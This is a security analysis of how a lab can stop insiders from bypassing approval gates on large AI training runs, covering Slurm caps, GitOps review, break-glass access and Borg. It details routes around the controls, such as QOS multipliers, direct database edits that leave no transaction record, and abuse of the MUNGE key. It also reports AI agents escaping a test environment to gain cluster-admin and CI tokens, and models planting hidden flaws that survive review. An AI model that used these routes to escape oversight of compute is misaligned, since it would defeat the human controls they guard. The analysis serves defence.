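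Write access to the submission script can extend well beyond the people with root. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents processors to AI labs, offers a version of Slurm that runs on Kubernetes. In instructions updated in September 2026, it tells customers to keep the script in a ConfigMap. Anyone who can edit that ConfigMap, including every cluster-admin, can change the gate without having any special role in Slurm. A lab that uses this service therefore has to list the administrators of both Slurm and Kubernetes.

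### Who could raise a cap of 1,000 GPUs

Suppose a lab limits its pretraining team's account to 1,000 GPUs. The cap applies to the combined use of the account and its sub-accounts at any one time, so the team can't get around it by splitting a run into smaller jobs. A 5,000-GPU job would wait in the queue indefinitely, unless the lab has set Slurm to reject such jobs at submission.

The lab should set this cap on GPUs in general. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* warns that Slurm doesn't apply a limit on one model of GPU to a job that doesn't specify a model.

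Any Operator or Admin can raise the cap with one command. SchedMD says such changes take effect immediately, but Wickham (2018) reported that problems with two changes lasted until the scheduler was restarted (*Having to restart slurmctld to detect changes made using sacctmgr*).

Operators and Admins can also let the team exceed its cap without editing the cap itself. A QOS can carry a multiplier that Slurm applies to the limits of any account using it. With a multiplier of 5, the team could run a job on 5,000 GPUs while the database still listed its cap as 1,000. An alarm on the account's cap would not go off, so the lab also needs alarms on every QOS.

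How far a coordinator can raise a team's cap depends on the parent account's cap. If the pretraining team's account belongs to a research account with a cap of 6,000 GPUs, a coordinator of the research account could raise the team's cap from 1,000 to 6,000. The lab could prevent this by lowering the research account's cap to 1,000, but every team in it would then have to share those GPUs, so it is simpler to turn off coordinators' database rights.

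The cap limits the account rather than its members, so a researcher who also belongs to an account with a larger allowance can submit the job there. Because coordinators can add users to the accounts they manage, the lab has to count the coordinators of every account without a suitable cap among the people who can help a researcher get around the limit.

Several people could raise or bypass the cap without any rank in the database:

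- Anyone who can edit slurm.conf could turn off the enforcement of limits for the whole cluster, from the next restart or reload.
- Anyone with root on the machine that runs slurmctld or slurmdbd could change the settings or the software there.
- Anyone who can write directly to the SQL database could change the stored cap.
- Anyone who can read the cluster's MUNGE key could send requests as SlurmUser. MUNGE is the program that SchedMD recommends for proving who sent a request.

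The MUNGE key may add the most people to the list of those who can reconfigure Slurm. Every machine in the cluster needs a copy, including the workers that run the jobs, and root on any of them can read it. A lab that uses a shared key therefore has to guard root on the workers as carefully as root on the scheduler's machine. In Kubernetes, root on one worker gives much less power than root on the control plane.

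Raising the cap for a few minutes would be enough to start an unapproved run, because Slurm doesn't cancel running jobs that exceed a limit when an administrator lowers it. Kueue similarly leaves admitted jobs alone when someone adds a check. A budget of GPU-minutes is stricter, because Slurm normally kills an account's running jobs once the budget runs out. With the enforcement option *safe*, however, Slurm starts a job only if the budget covers the whole run, then lets it finish even if someone cuts the budget later. Most research teams would prefer *safe* because it avoids losing a training run halfway through when the budget runs out, but it also removes an automatic way to stop an unapproved run.

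### Direct access to the database

slurmdbd logs in to the SQL database with a name and password from slurmdbd.conf, and SchedMD's setup instructions give that login full rights over Slurm's tables. Anyone who can read the file could use the same login to change a limit, or to change the field that makes someone an Admin. The database's own administrators could do so too. People who restore its backups could bring back an older, higher cap.

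Cluster staff have sometimes needed this access for ordinary repairs. Taylor (2016), in *SLURM*, described fixing a fault at the University of Florida by deleting user records directly from the database. Richardson (2016), in *Cleaning up errors in slurmdbd*, asked how to correct some job records, and SchedMD replied that they would have to be corrected by hand in the database. Both cases are ten years old, and a member of the mailing list slurm-users (2025) recommended the safer method of exporting the data to a file, editing it and letting slurmdbd reload it. But a lab that has run Slurm for years may have several people who learned the database password during a past repair.

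A direct edit to the database might not take effect at once, because it bypasses slurmdbd, which normally sends each change to slurmctld. The old limit would probably stay in force until slurmctld next loaded its limits from the database.

The edit also probably wouldn't appear in Slurm's transaction record. sacctmgr can list past changes to users, accounts and limits, with the time, author and details of each. slurmdbd creates these entries when it handles a change, so a change that bypasses slurmdbd should leave no entry. SchedMD's source code shows that the list comes from the SQL database, so someone with full rights to the database could also alter or delete existing entries.

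Slurm can also delete old entries. It keeps them forever by default, but the sample configuration in SchedMD's manual deletes them after 12 months without archiving them. A lab that copied the sample would have no record of who raised a cap two years ago. The record also omits edits to slurm.conf and the submission script, because those edits don't go through slurmdbd.

slurmdbd has an optional log of every request it receives, with the sender's identity and address and the type of request. The database software can keep its own log of queries, which would show direct edits. Both logs need the same kind of separate server as the Kubernetes audit log.

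A lab can also export its limits every hour and compare them with an approved copy. The comparison would reveal a raised cap even if no log recorded the change. Since version 25.05, the export has included QOS settings, so it would also show a new multiplier. The file format has a field for each user's rank, which should help the lab spot an unexpected Admin. But the program that makes the export must run as an Admin or root, so the people who control it belong on the list.

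### Adding a second approver

Like Kubernetes, Slurm has no built-in second approver for configuration changes. The sacctmgr manual, as updated in November 2026, describes only a confirmation prompt, which is shown to the person who typed the command and which that person can skip with an option. In SchedMD's reply to Berkeley Lab, the user had 30 seconds to answer the prompt. Kubernetes gives a lab finer control over what one person can do, through custom roles and policies on disk, whereas Slurm's Operator rank covers every limit in the database. Slurm's closest equivalent to a policy on disk is the submission script, which Operators and Admins can't edit without access to the file.

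The lab therefore has to require the second approval outside Slurm. It could take the Operator and Admin ranks away from people and give the Admin rank to one service account, which loads limits only from a file that two engineers have reviewed. Keeping the exported file in version control, as the slurm-users member suggested, would preserve a history of changes but wouldn't require anyone else to agree to them.

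sacctmgr has a loading mode that suits this arrangement. It makes every account, user and QOS in the file match the file's limits, and returns any limit that the file omits to its default. If someone has raised the 1,000-GPU cap by hand, the next load puts it back. The mode never deletes anything, though, and it ignores whatever the file doesn't mention. An unreviewed QOS with a multiplier of 5 would survive every load, as would an extra Admin. The lab would still need the hourly comparison to find them.

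People who lose their Slurm ranks can still use root access or the database password if they have them. SchedMD recommends putting the SQL database on a separate machine for larger systems, mainly to help them run well. A lab could have a different team administer that machine to keep the scheduler's engineers from rewriting the transaction record, but it would also have to deny those engineers access to slurmdbd.conf, which contains the database password.

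## OpenAI's research clusters: changing configuration through a reviewed repository

Neither Kubernetes nor Slurm has a built-in way to require a second person's approval for changes to the approval gate, so labs usually add that requirement in the repository that holds the cluster's configuration. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) outlines such an arrangement at OpenAI. OpenAI called the June 2024 post a snapshot that would change, but still referred to it in a February 2025 update on its voluntary safety commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

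### The 2024 architecture

OpenAI ran its research clusters on Kubernetes in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It managed identities with Azure Entra ID and used Kubernetes roles to limit what people and programs could do. Admission policies set a security baseline for containers' privileges and network access. OpenAI doesn't mention job size in its post, so it's unclear whether the company had an approval gate for large jobs.

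OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to control access to sensitive resources. When an employee requests a role, AccessManager sends the request to the approvers listed in the resource's policy. Policies can be strict or flexible, and the one for the storage that holds model weights requires approval from more than one person. Grants for sensitive resources expire after a set period unless the employee renews them. OpenAI also connected GPT-4, one of its models, to suggest a specific role for the resource an employee wanted, so that fewer people would get broad roles. GPT-4 only made suggestions, which people still checked.

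A lab could put cluster-admin behind a service like this, so that an engineer would need two colleagues' agreement to hold the role and would hold it for two hours instead of all year. OpenAI doesn't say who has to approve a renewal, though. If engineers can renew the role without anyone else's approval, they effectively have standing access again.

OpenAI changed the infrastructure itself through continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipelines, which are programs that test each change and then install it. The pipelines installed from a deployment branch, the version of the repository meant for the running system, and merging into that branch required multi-party approval. They enforced the expected configuration each time the infrastructure changed, usually several times a day. OpenAI wrote that exceptions were sometimes vital, provided other controls compensated for them.

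### What OpenAI has changed since

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke out of their test environment and gained cluster-admin on a research cluster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company afterwards reconfigured the research environment to "reduce standing privileges" and to remove shared services that might be vulnerable.

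Fewer standing privileges should mean fewer people can bypass the repository at any given moment. But OpenAI gives no numbers and names no roles, so the reduction in administrators could be large or small. The company was also trying to contain its models rather than its staff, and many of the privileges it removed may have belonged to service accounts.

Other changes should make a manual edit easier to notice. OpenAI said in its technical report on the July incident that it was setting up the same basic monitoring across its research environments, including activity in the control plane and in the systems that grant access. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman says in *The Defender's Window* that the company also has its models search for identities with more rights than they should have. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced stronger containment of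 models during training and evaluation, which the company tested by having its strongest models attack it. This kind of containment doesn't restrict the engineers who administer it.

The August post also reported that OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, was on hold while the company gathered evidence that its safeguards worked. An approval gate could have backed up that decision, but the post doesn't mention any software that would have rejected the run if someone had submitted it. A week later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promised clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Those rules are for people, and a scheduler might or might not enforce them.

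In November 2026, OpenAI described *Control Room*, a control that software enforces. It covers research inference, meaning work in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains how it works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of a job that has to stop, and the program that runs the model refuses that job's next request. If Control Room fails, or somebody turns it off or tampers with it, requests are refused by default until it is working again.

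An insider would therefore gain nothing by switching Control Room off, just as crashing a Kubernetes webhook set to *Fail* doesn't let requests through. They would have to make Control Room return the wrong answer, or change the program that queries it. But Control Room stops jobs rather than acting as an approval gate, because a job can run until someone marks it. It would probably also miss an unapproved pretraining run, because pretraining mostly doesn't depend on inference. Reinforcement learning does, since a model has to produce answers before they can be rewarded.

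### One change, from proposal to cluster

Keeping configuration in a repository and having software apply it is called GitOps, after the version-control program Git. OpenAI's 2024 post describes a similar practice without using the term or naming the tools. Many other Kubernetes users apply their configuration with Argo CD or Flux, two open-source programs.

Suppose a lab's admission policy requires approval for jobs above 1,000 processors, and an engineer wants to raise the threshold to 6,000. The engineer makes a separate copy of the deployment branch, edits one line and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the copy back. Colleagues can see the old line next to the new one. Automated tests then run, and if one checks that the policy rejects an unapproved job for 5,000 processors, it fails. The engineer can edit that test in the same pull request, so a reviewer should look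 hard at any proposal that changes both the policy and its tests.

The service that hosts the repository then blocks the merge until enough colleagues have approved the change. On GitHub, for example, authors can't approve their own pull requests. "Multi-party approval" at OpenAI could mean the author and one reviewer, or two reviewers besides the author. The lab should set the service to cancel existing approvals whenever the author edits the change, so that the reviewers have approved the final version.

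Merging adds the change to the deployment branch, with the author's name, the date and the text it replaced. This history is hard to rewrite without being noticed, because each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it. Altering an old entry changes all the later fingerprints, which any engineer with a copy of the repository could detect. The approvals are less secure because the hosting service keeps them in its own records rather than in Git.

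The deployment software then detects the merge and sends the new threshold to the API server, using its own service account. Neither the engineer nor the reviewer needs any rights in the cluster. This is the best reason to use GitOps for the gate, because a lab can take cluster-admin away from the people who used it for routine changes without stopping their work. Kubernetes' audit log records the service account instead of the engineer, so an investigator has to check the repository to find out who was responsible, but any change to the gate from a different account is easy to spot.

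Finally, the software checks for manual edits. If a cluster-admin raises the threshold to 6,000 directly in the cluster, the file still contains 1,000, and the software can restore that number. Flux normally does this at regular intervals. Argo CD only reports the difference unless an administrator has turned on automatic correction. OpenAI's pipelines, as the company described them in 2024, acted when somebody changed the infrastructure, so a manual edit made late on a Friday night might have lasted until people came back to work.

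Correcting the threshold, even quickly, doesn't stop a large job that started while it was raised. Each correction to the gate should therefore set off an alarm, and someone should check which jobs started during that time.

The comparison also covers only what the repository describes. If an administrator adds a second queue without an approval gate, the software may leave it in place because the repository doesn't mention it. Slurm's loading mode has the same weakness. The lab needs a separate check for queues, roles and bindings that don't appear in the repository.

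### Who can go around the review

Anyone who still has cluster-admin can bypass the merge rule, at least until the next correction. Several other groups can too, and some of them may have no rights in the cluster.

Repository administrators can change the merge rule. On GitHub, they can also merge without the required approvals under an ordinary branch rule, unless the rule is set to apply to administrators. A lab can prevent both by setting the rule for the whole organization (the company-wide account that contains its repositories) and exempting no one. The organization's owners can still edit the rule, so the lab should have very few owners and alert another team whenever one of them changes it.

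Engineers will ask for an exemption for emergencies like OpenAI's December 2024 outage. The lab can give the exemption to a separate emergency account, which makes each use easy to see, instead of leaving it on on-call engineers' everyday accounts.

Even without exemptions, a rule that "another engineer" must approve lets the author choose the reviewer. At a lab where 400 engineers can approve changes, the author can ask any of the other 399 and needs only one who will approve without checking carefully. The lab can instead require a named owner to approve changes to particular files. On GitHub, the list of owners is a file in the repository, so it needs a named owner too, as do the tests, the pipeline definitions and any settings that the policy reads. The owners should come from a team that isn't requesting the processors, and there should be more than two of them so that engineers don't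 ask for an exemption when owners are on holiday.

Signed commits address a different weakness, which is that Git lets people enter any name as the author of a change. A signature proves that the change came from someone with a particular private key, and both Argo CD and Flux can reject changes that aren't signed with a trusted key. That would help if an intruder or an employee of the hosting service bypassed the merge rule to insert a change. A signature doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the change. When engineers merge through GitHub's website, GitHub signs the result with its own key, which shows only that the merge went through GitHub.

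Administrators of the deployment software can point it at a different repository or branch, where no merge rule applies. The software's service account is also worth taking over, since standard installations of Argo CD and Flux have rights over the whole cluster. A lab can narrow those rights, but the software that maintains the approval gate must still be able to change it. A lab could run two copies of the software. One would handle everyday applications and have no rights over admission policies, queues or roles. The other would handle only those policies, queues and roles, and would have three or four administrators. Roles belong with the second copy because Kubernetes stops an account from granting permissions it lacks, so software that installs everyone's roles ends up with nearly every permission itself.

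In 2024, OpenAI restricted who could create, access or start infrastructure pipelines, because the CI/CD service could read secrets such as passwords. It also restricted access to the machines that ran the pipelines. Someone who can run their own program in such a pipeline might be able to use those secrets without merging a change. In July 2026, the agents that had gained cluster-admin also obtained tokens for their environment's continuous-integration platform. OpenAI doesn't say whether those tokens would have let the agents change any configuration.

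Automatic correction has a pause setting because engineers can't repair a cluster by hand if the software keeps undoing the repair. In Argo CD and Flux, this setting is normally stored in the cluster where the software runs, so a cluster-admin there can change it. The lab can move the deployment software to a separate cluster with different administrators and make each pause expire after an hour. It can also have another team run a program that only compares the gate with the repository and raises an alarm if they differ, even during a pause.

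The administrators of the identity service may be the easiest group to overlook. If the repository and a service like AccessManager both rely on it to verify identity, an administrator who can reset a colleague's login could log in as that colleague and give the second approval. At OpenAI in 2024, this would have meant the administrators of Azure Entra ID. A lab should require a second person to agree before anyone resets a named owner's login, and should notify the owner through another channel.

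### Whether approval means scrutiny

A merge rule counts approvals regardless of how carefully the reviewer examined the change.

Teammates are the natural reviewers, because they know the files and will notice if someone has typed 6,000 instead of 600. They are less suited to stopping abuse, because a teammate will soon need the author's approval for something else, and both may report to the manager who wants the larger job to run. Someone from the security team has less reason to go along with abuse but may not know whether 6,000 is a sensible number. A lab can require approval from both a teammate and someone on the security team. For a file that changes a few times a year, the extra approval adds very little work.

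A reviewer could also easily miss the new threshold in an upgrade that touches 2,000 lines. Requiring changes to the gate to come in a separate pull request would solve most of this, because the threshold would be hard to miss with nothing else there. The pipeline could also display a notice at the top of the page that jobs of 1,001 to 6,000 processors will no longer need approval.

OpenAI wrote after the July incident that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, or from someone who lacked the security context for a change. For example, one engineer might exempt a namespace from the size limit for a two-day test. A month later, the exemption is still in place, and another engineer gives a research team access to the namespace because it is empty. Each reviewer could reasonably approve the change they saw, but together the two changes let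 the research team bypass the gate.

Testing the running system can catch this when review doesn't. OpenAI recommends that organisations have AI agents continuously try to break their most important security guarantees. The hourly oversized test job is a version of this that needs far fewer resources, provided it runs in every namespace.

If a coding agent opens a pull request under its own account, the engineer who gave it the task might be able to approve the change. The change would be recorded as having two parties, although only one person was involved. The lab should treat that engineer as the author and require someone else's approval.

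A lab can also use AI as a reviewer. Brockman writes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, checks code changes and identifies vulnerabilities before deployment. An AI reviewer can read all 2,000 lines of an upgrade faster than any colleague could. But if the same model writes and reviews a change, it may miss its own mistakes, and a model that introduced a flaw deliberately can't be relied on to report it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, places a model that "can insert subtle flaws or hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review" in the second of its three tiers for loss-of-control risk.

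Brockman advises other organisations to keep human review for consequential changes, but changing a single number in a settings file doesn't look consequential. The lab should decide in advance which changes count, by listing the files that control the approval gate, so that the decision isn't left to a model or to whoever opens the pull request.

### What OpenAI leaves open

OpenAI doesn't say who its approvers are. Two friends on the same infrastructure team might be enough to merge a change, or an engineer and that engineer's manager. A senior executive who wanted the gate open would only need authority over enough approvers. An approver outside the executive's chain of command would be harder to pressure.

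It is also unclear whether changing an admission policy requires stricter review than other infrastructure changes. The 2024 post lists model weight storage as a resource that requires multi-party approval. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights, but it doesn't mention the scheduler or its policies. This focus on weights makes sense for preventing theft, but someone who wants to start an unapproved run needs to change the configuration, and the general merge rule may be its only protection.

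AccessManager's policies determine who approves each request, so it also matters who can change them. The merge rule protects the policies if they are files in the reviewed repository. But if an administrator can edit them directly in the service, that person could become the only approver for cluster-admin and bypass the requirement for two signatures.

OpenAI hired a security consultancy to test the research environment and has its own red team, which simulates attacks, but the post doesn't give their findings. OpenAI deliberately left out details of how it detects intruders, which is reasonable because they would help an attacker. A statement that policy changes need two approvals, including one from outside the infrastructure team, with no exemptions, would reveal much less.

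## OpenAI's December 2024 outage and emergency access for on-call engineers

A change can pass through a repository and a deployment pipeline and still break every cluster it reaches. Engineers may then need another way to deploy the fix, as OpenAI's did on 11 December 2024, because the normal route depends on the clusters that are down.

### Locked out of the control plane

According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the company wanted better data on its control planes, so it built a telemetry service, a program that collects measurements from other systems. Engineers tried it on a test cluster and saw no problems. They merged the change at 2:23 pm Pacific time, and the pipeline applied it to all of the company's hundreds of clusters between 2:51 and 3:20.

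The service made every machine in a cluster send requests to the API server, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. Thousands of machines did this at once, which caused the control planes of most of the large clusters to fail. Kubernetes can usually keep running existing software without a control plane, but OpenAI's services found one another through DNS, a directory of addresses that depended on the control plane. Services could still use recent addresses saved on each machine until those expired over the next 20 minutes, so the damage was hard to see until the rollout had reached the whole fleet.

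Alarms went off at 3:13, and by 3:16 the engineers knew the cause. They had to delete the telemetry service, but the deletion had to go through the API servers, which were too overloaded to handle it. To remedy this, the engineers made the clusters smaller, blocked network access to the administrative APIs, and gave the API servers more resources, all at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 7:38.

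The Surfing Complexity blog post *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up*, from the same week, compares the outage with Facebook's in 2021, which also broke the tools engineers would have used to investigate it. The post points out that OpenAI's engineers had to improvise, and that any of their remedies could have made things worse.

OpenAI promised improvements including slower rollouts and less dependence on the control plane. It also promised break-glass mechanisms that would let engineers reach the Kubernetes API servers "in any circumstances". Break-glass access lets an engineer skip the normal approval in an emergency.

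### Priority or extra rights

The engineers presumably already had permission to delete the telemetry service, but the API servers couldn't process the request. A lab can fix that without giving anyone more power over the approval gate.

Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* describes a feature that sorts requests into queues so that one badly behaved program doesn't crowd out the others. Requests from the system:masters group skip the queues, and administrators can exempt other groups too. A lab could exempt its on-call engineers while giving them a role that can delete ordinary workloads but not admission policies. A Kubernetes engineer who blogs at ahmet.im works with a similar arrangement that ranks administrators' requests above those of service accounts. He says outsiders don't know whether OpenAI used the feature, or whether it would have been enough.

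Prioritizing requests won't help if the API server has stopped responding. Two of OpenAI's remedies, adding resources to the API servers and blocking their network traffic, required control of the systems beneath the API. On a cluster that a lab runs itself, people with that control can often also change the policy files on the API server's disk. Read literally, "in any circumstances" includes times when the server is unresponsive, and repairing it may require root access to its machine.

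### Keeping the gate closed during repairs

Reliability engineers have good reason to want someone who can act at once. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two global outages in late 2025. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that in both, the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, and some internal systems were unavailable because they depended on others that had failed. Similarly, if an approval service runs on the cluster that is down, nobody can use it to approve the repair.

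Emergency cluster-admin access would also let an engineer switch off the approval gate. But repairing a cluster almost never requires starting a new 5,000-processor training run, so the lab can keep the gate on during repairs and leave new runs until morning. If an approved run crashed in the outage, the lab can let it restart under its original approval, as long as the job hasn't changed.

Handling an emergency is harder when the approval gate itself has broken, for instance because a webhook set to *Fail* has crashed and the API server is rejecting every new job. The lab can limit the damage beforehand by applying the webhook only where large jobs can run, so that a crash delays those jobs but doesn't block repairs.

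A role narrower than cluster-admin might lack a permission that an emergency repair needs. A better option is to grant full cluster-admin and have a policy stored on the API server's disk reject changes to the gate. Someone with root access to the control plane could still defeat that policy, so the lab should keep root access as a separate emergency right with stricter conditions.

Official guidance mostly favours fewer restrictions on emergency accounts. Microsoft tells customers of Entra ID, the identity service that OpenAI's research clusters used in 2024, to exempt these accounts from any policy that could block them from signing in. *Break glass access*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends an emergency role that can bypass service control policies, which are limits that a company sets on all its accounts. Both recommendations make sense when a faulty policy may have caused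 the emergency. A lab can follow them for signing in and still apply the approval gate to emergency accounts, since the gate doesn't stop anyone from signing in.

AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* mentions a narrower option, which limits emergency rights to chosen namespaces and so gives no direct access to the queues and admission policies. AWS considers cluster-wide rights better for most emergencies because the fault could be anywhere. That is reasonable, and with the policy on disk, a lab doesn't have to choose between broad emergency rights and protecting its admission policies.

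Companies tend to give more people emergency rights after a bad outage, which makes it more important to exclude the approval gate from those rights. Before its two outages, Cloudflare restricted its break-glass routes to "a handful of people". By spring 2026, it had opened them to more people, with backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services.

### Eighteen engineers, one week each

Most engineering teams share emergency work through an on-call rota, a schedule of who responds to alarms. Suppose a lab has 18 infrastructure engineers, each on call for one week in 18, and that emergency cluster-admin access is enough to switch off the approval gate.

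If all 18 engineers hold the emergency right permanently, any of them can act alone on any given day, whereas only the engineer on call can if the right moves with the rota. Permanent rights add up to 936 engineer-weeks of access a year, compared with 52 under the rota. An intruder who steals one engineer's credentials would then have a 1 in 18 chance of getting the emergency right immediately, rather than being certain to get it.

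The rota helps much less against an engineer who is willing to wait. Everyone's turn comes round within 18 weeks, and someone who decided on a random day to misuse the right would wait about eight weeks on average. During a six-week pause in training like Anthropic's, six of the 18 engineers would hold the right, or seven if the pause began in the middle of a shift. Engineers also often swap shifts, usually for innocent reasons, so an insider may not have to wait at all. Anyone who can edit the rota, including the administrators of the scheduling software, can also put themselves on it.

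A job that an engineer starts on the last evening of a shift can keep running after the shift ends, so the lab also needs to know each time someone uses emergency access. In AWS's EKS design, an engineer must activate the emergency role before using it, and by default a session lasts at most an hour. The engineer can still activate the role at any time during the on-call week, but each use is a separate event that someone can investigate.

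A second engineer's confirmation changes the numbers much more than the rota does:

| Arrangement | Able to act alone today | Able to act alone at some point in 18 weeks | Pairs who could act together today |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 hold the right permanently | 18 | 18 | Not needed |
| The right moves with the rota | 1 | 18 | Not needed |
| Rota, and any colleague can confirm | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Rota, and only the backup engineer can confirm | 0 | 0 | 1 |

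With a named backup, the on-call engineer can't pick a friend who is sure to agree. The lab could also choose the backup from the security team's rota, so that the two don't share a manager.

If the backup takes five minutes to answer, the repair starts five minutes later. On 11 December 2024 the engineers took 80 minutes to recover the first cluster after finding the cause, and they were working on three remedies at once, so they can't have been short of colleagues. At night, the backup might sleep through the call. Calling a third and a fourth person is safer than letting the on-call engineer go ahead alone after 15 minutes without an answer, because an engineer who wanted to act alone would only have to choose a quiet hour.

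### How official guidance treats the second person

Amazon's documents differ on whether emergency access should need two people. In AWS's advice on break-glass accounts, one trusted person often has the password and another has the hardware key needed to log in, so neither can get in alone. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* calls for approval from the user's peers or managers, day and night, with requests moving up the management chain until someone approves. The EKS design doesn't require a second person, but the engineer must have proved their identity within the past hour by logging in with a second factor, such as a code from a device.

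The split login is the strongest of the three for an approval gate, because a chain of managers could end with the executive who wants the unapproved run.

Microsoft asks for at least two emergency accounts that always hold Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra ID, with credentials that never expire. It doesn't require a second person to approve their use, since there may be nobody left to do so. In one situation it has in mind, a company could require approval for every administrator role and then delete the last approver. A lab can avoid that lockout without letting one person in alone by splitting each account's login between two people, with a different pair for each account.

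Sealed credentials, which the lab locks away until an emergency, need similar care. Microsoft recommends keeping them in fireproof safes in separate places, which protects against a fire but not against an administrator who knows the combinations. Retrieving them is also slow if someone has to drive to the office. A lab could reserve them for rare outages of its identity service and use a colleague's confirmation in other emergencies. The confirmation has to work without the cluster, since AWS warns against emergency routes that depend on the same systems as normal access.

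The US government's catalogue of security controls also provides for both needs. One control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(10) Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms*, is an override that only roles chosen in advance can use, under conditions set in advance. For the two-person control, G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* suggests rotating the people involved, as an on-call rota already does, to make collusion harder. It also advises weighing the risk of delay where a response has to be immediate.

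Barrett, Joyner and colleagues suggest in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter from a book by Google engineers, that two-person approval can itself be the break-glass mechanism. This lets engineers skip the repository and code review, which may be down or too slow, without giving any one of them broad power. That seems right for most on-call work. They also warn that the approval is of little value if the second person can't say no, for instance to a manager standing at their desk, and suggest letting approvers refer a request to the security team afterwards.

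### Alarms, reviews and drills

If a lab lets one engineer act alone, it has to rely on finding out quickly when that engineer does so. Microsoft recommends alerting other administrators whenever someone signs in to an emergency account. AWS's EKS design sends the alert to the on-call engineers. The engineer on call may be the person who just used the emergency access, so the alert should also go to the security team.

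The user must also be unable to silence the alert. AWS recommends collecting the logs in a separate account. But it also suggests keeping break-glass users in the company's management account, and an administrator of that account has privileged access to every other account, probably including the one that holds the logs. A text message sent at the moment of login is safer because nobody can recall it.

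AWS also advises an alert when someone uses emergency access outside a declared emergency. This catches engineers who bypass the pipeline because direct changes are easier, which AWS warns about. It doesn't catch misuse during a real outage, when everybody expects the account to be active. Changes to the gate need a separate alert that goes off whether or not there is an emergency.

It can be hard to tell afterwards what an engineer did. Barrett and colleagues point out that a log may show only that someone opened a session on a machine, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record commands. Shared accounts, which Microsoft offers as the default, also make it harder to tell who the engineer was. AWS prefers one account per person, and its EKS design attaches the engineer's own username to everything in the session. The lab can partly avoid these problems for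 the approval gate by comparing its settings before and after each use of emergency access with the approved version, and listing every large job that started in between.

Someone then has to read the results. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a team that reviews the past week's emergency access at its weekly meeting, where colleagues can spot an action that only looks routine. A week is rather long to wait, because an unapproved job on 5,000 processors would use 840,000 processor-hours by then, and a smaller job might have finished. The lab should review emergency access the next day and include someone from outside the team.

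Emergency access that nobody has practised may not work when needed. Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days, and again when administrators leave, with new combinations for the safes. Cloudflare's drill in April 2026 involved more than 200 people. AWS recommends checking that the system refuses an engineer who hasn't used a second factor or whose login is too old. A lab with an approval gate should also test that the system refuses when an engineer tries to change the gate from the emergency account. Microsoft advises telling the monitoring staff about each drill beforehand, so the lab should review drills as carefully as real use.

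### Since OpenAI's promise

OpenAI has not said publicly whether it built the mechanism it promised in 2024, who can use it, or whether anyone reviews each use.

OpenAI's later accounts of outages give only hints about whether it kept its promise of emergency access to the API servers. On the night of 9 June 2025, six months after the promise, a routine update cut many of its GPU servers off from the network, and the last of them weren't back until three the next afternoon. OpenAI blamed part of the delay on the "absence of break-glass tooling" for restoring the connections, and said it was planning regular disaster recovery drills. That tooling was for network connections, so OpenAI might have kept its promise and still lacked it. After another faulty configuration rollout on 2 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) promised stronger checks on such changes and didn't mention emergency access.

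It is also unclear whether the promise applies to the research clusters, where OpenAI does its large training runs. The 2024 account covers ChatGPT, the API and the video generator Sora. When those fail, customers notice within minutes, which is a good reason to let one engineer act immediately. A failed research cluster wastes expensive processor time but doesn't cut off customers, so OpenAI could more easily wait ten minutes there for a second engineer.

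## Google's Borg: production changes without standing human access

Google has published papers, slides and book chapters on how it took standing access away from the engineers who run Borg, one of the world's largest cluster schedulers. No other company has documented such an attempt as fully. OpenAI, for example, has published a few paragraphs on who can change its clusters.

### Borg and Google's AI training

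Borg is the cluster scheduler that Google built for its own data centres. It strongly influenced the design of Kubernetes, according to *The Computer System Trail* (2026). Google groups its machines into cells. In each cell, a central controller called Borg Prime decides which programs run on which machines, and an agent on every machine, the borglet, starts and stops them.

Borg also schedules AI training. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes how it runs jobs on supercomputers with 4,096 TPUs, the chips that Google designs for AI. A researcher requests a certain number and arrangement of chips, and Borg puts the request in a queue. When the job's turn comes, Borg picks blocks of 64 chips, another program sets optical switches to connect them, and the borglets check the hardware and start the job. The paper doesn't describe anyone approving a large job, though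 Google may have an approval gate that the paper leaves out.

Google trained at least one version of Gemini, its main family of models, on TPUs, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, which doesn't name the scheduler. In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues analyse Google's internal TPU fleet and mention Borg only as an example of a scheduler. Borg very probably schedules Gemini's training too, but that is an inference.

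### What Borg checks before a job starts

Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) checks software before Borg runs it. Google (2019) announced it as a way to reduce insider risk, and Lees and Chuvakin (2025) still describe it as how the company verifies its software. It is mainly meant to stop any one employee from accessing users' data without authorisation. It treats malicious employees, careless employees and intruders with stolen accounts the same way.

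Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the steps for changing a program. An engineer edits the code in the company's central repository, and at least one other engineer reviews the change. An isolated build system then builds the program and signs a certificate recording which source code it used, so nobody can alter the program afterwards without invalidating the signature.

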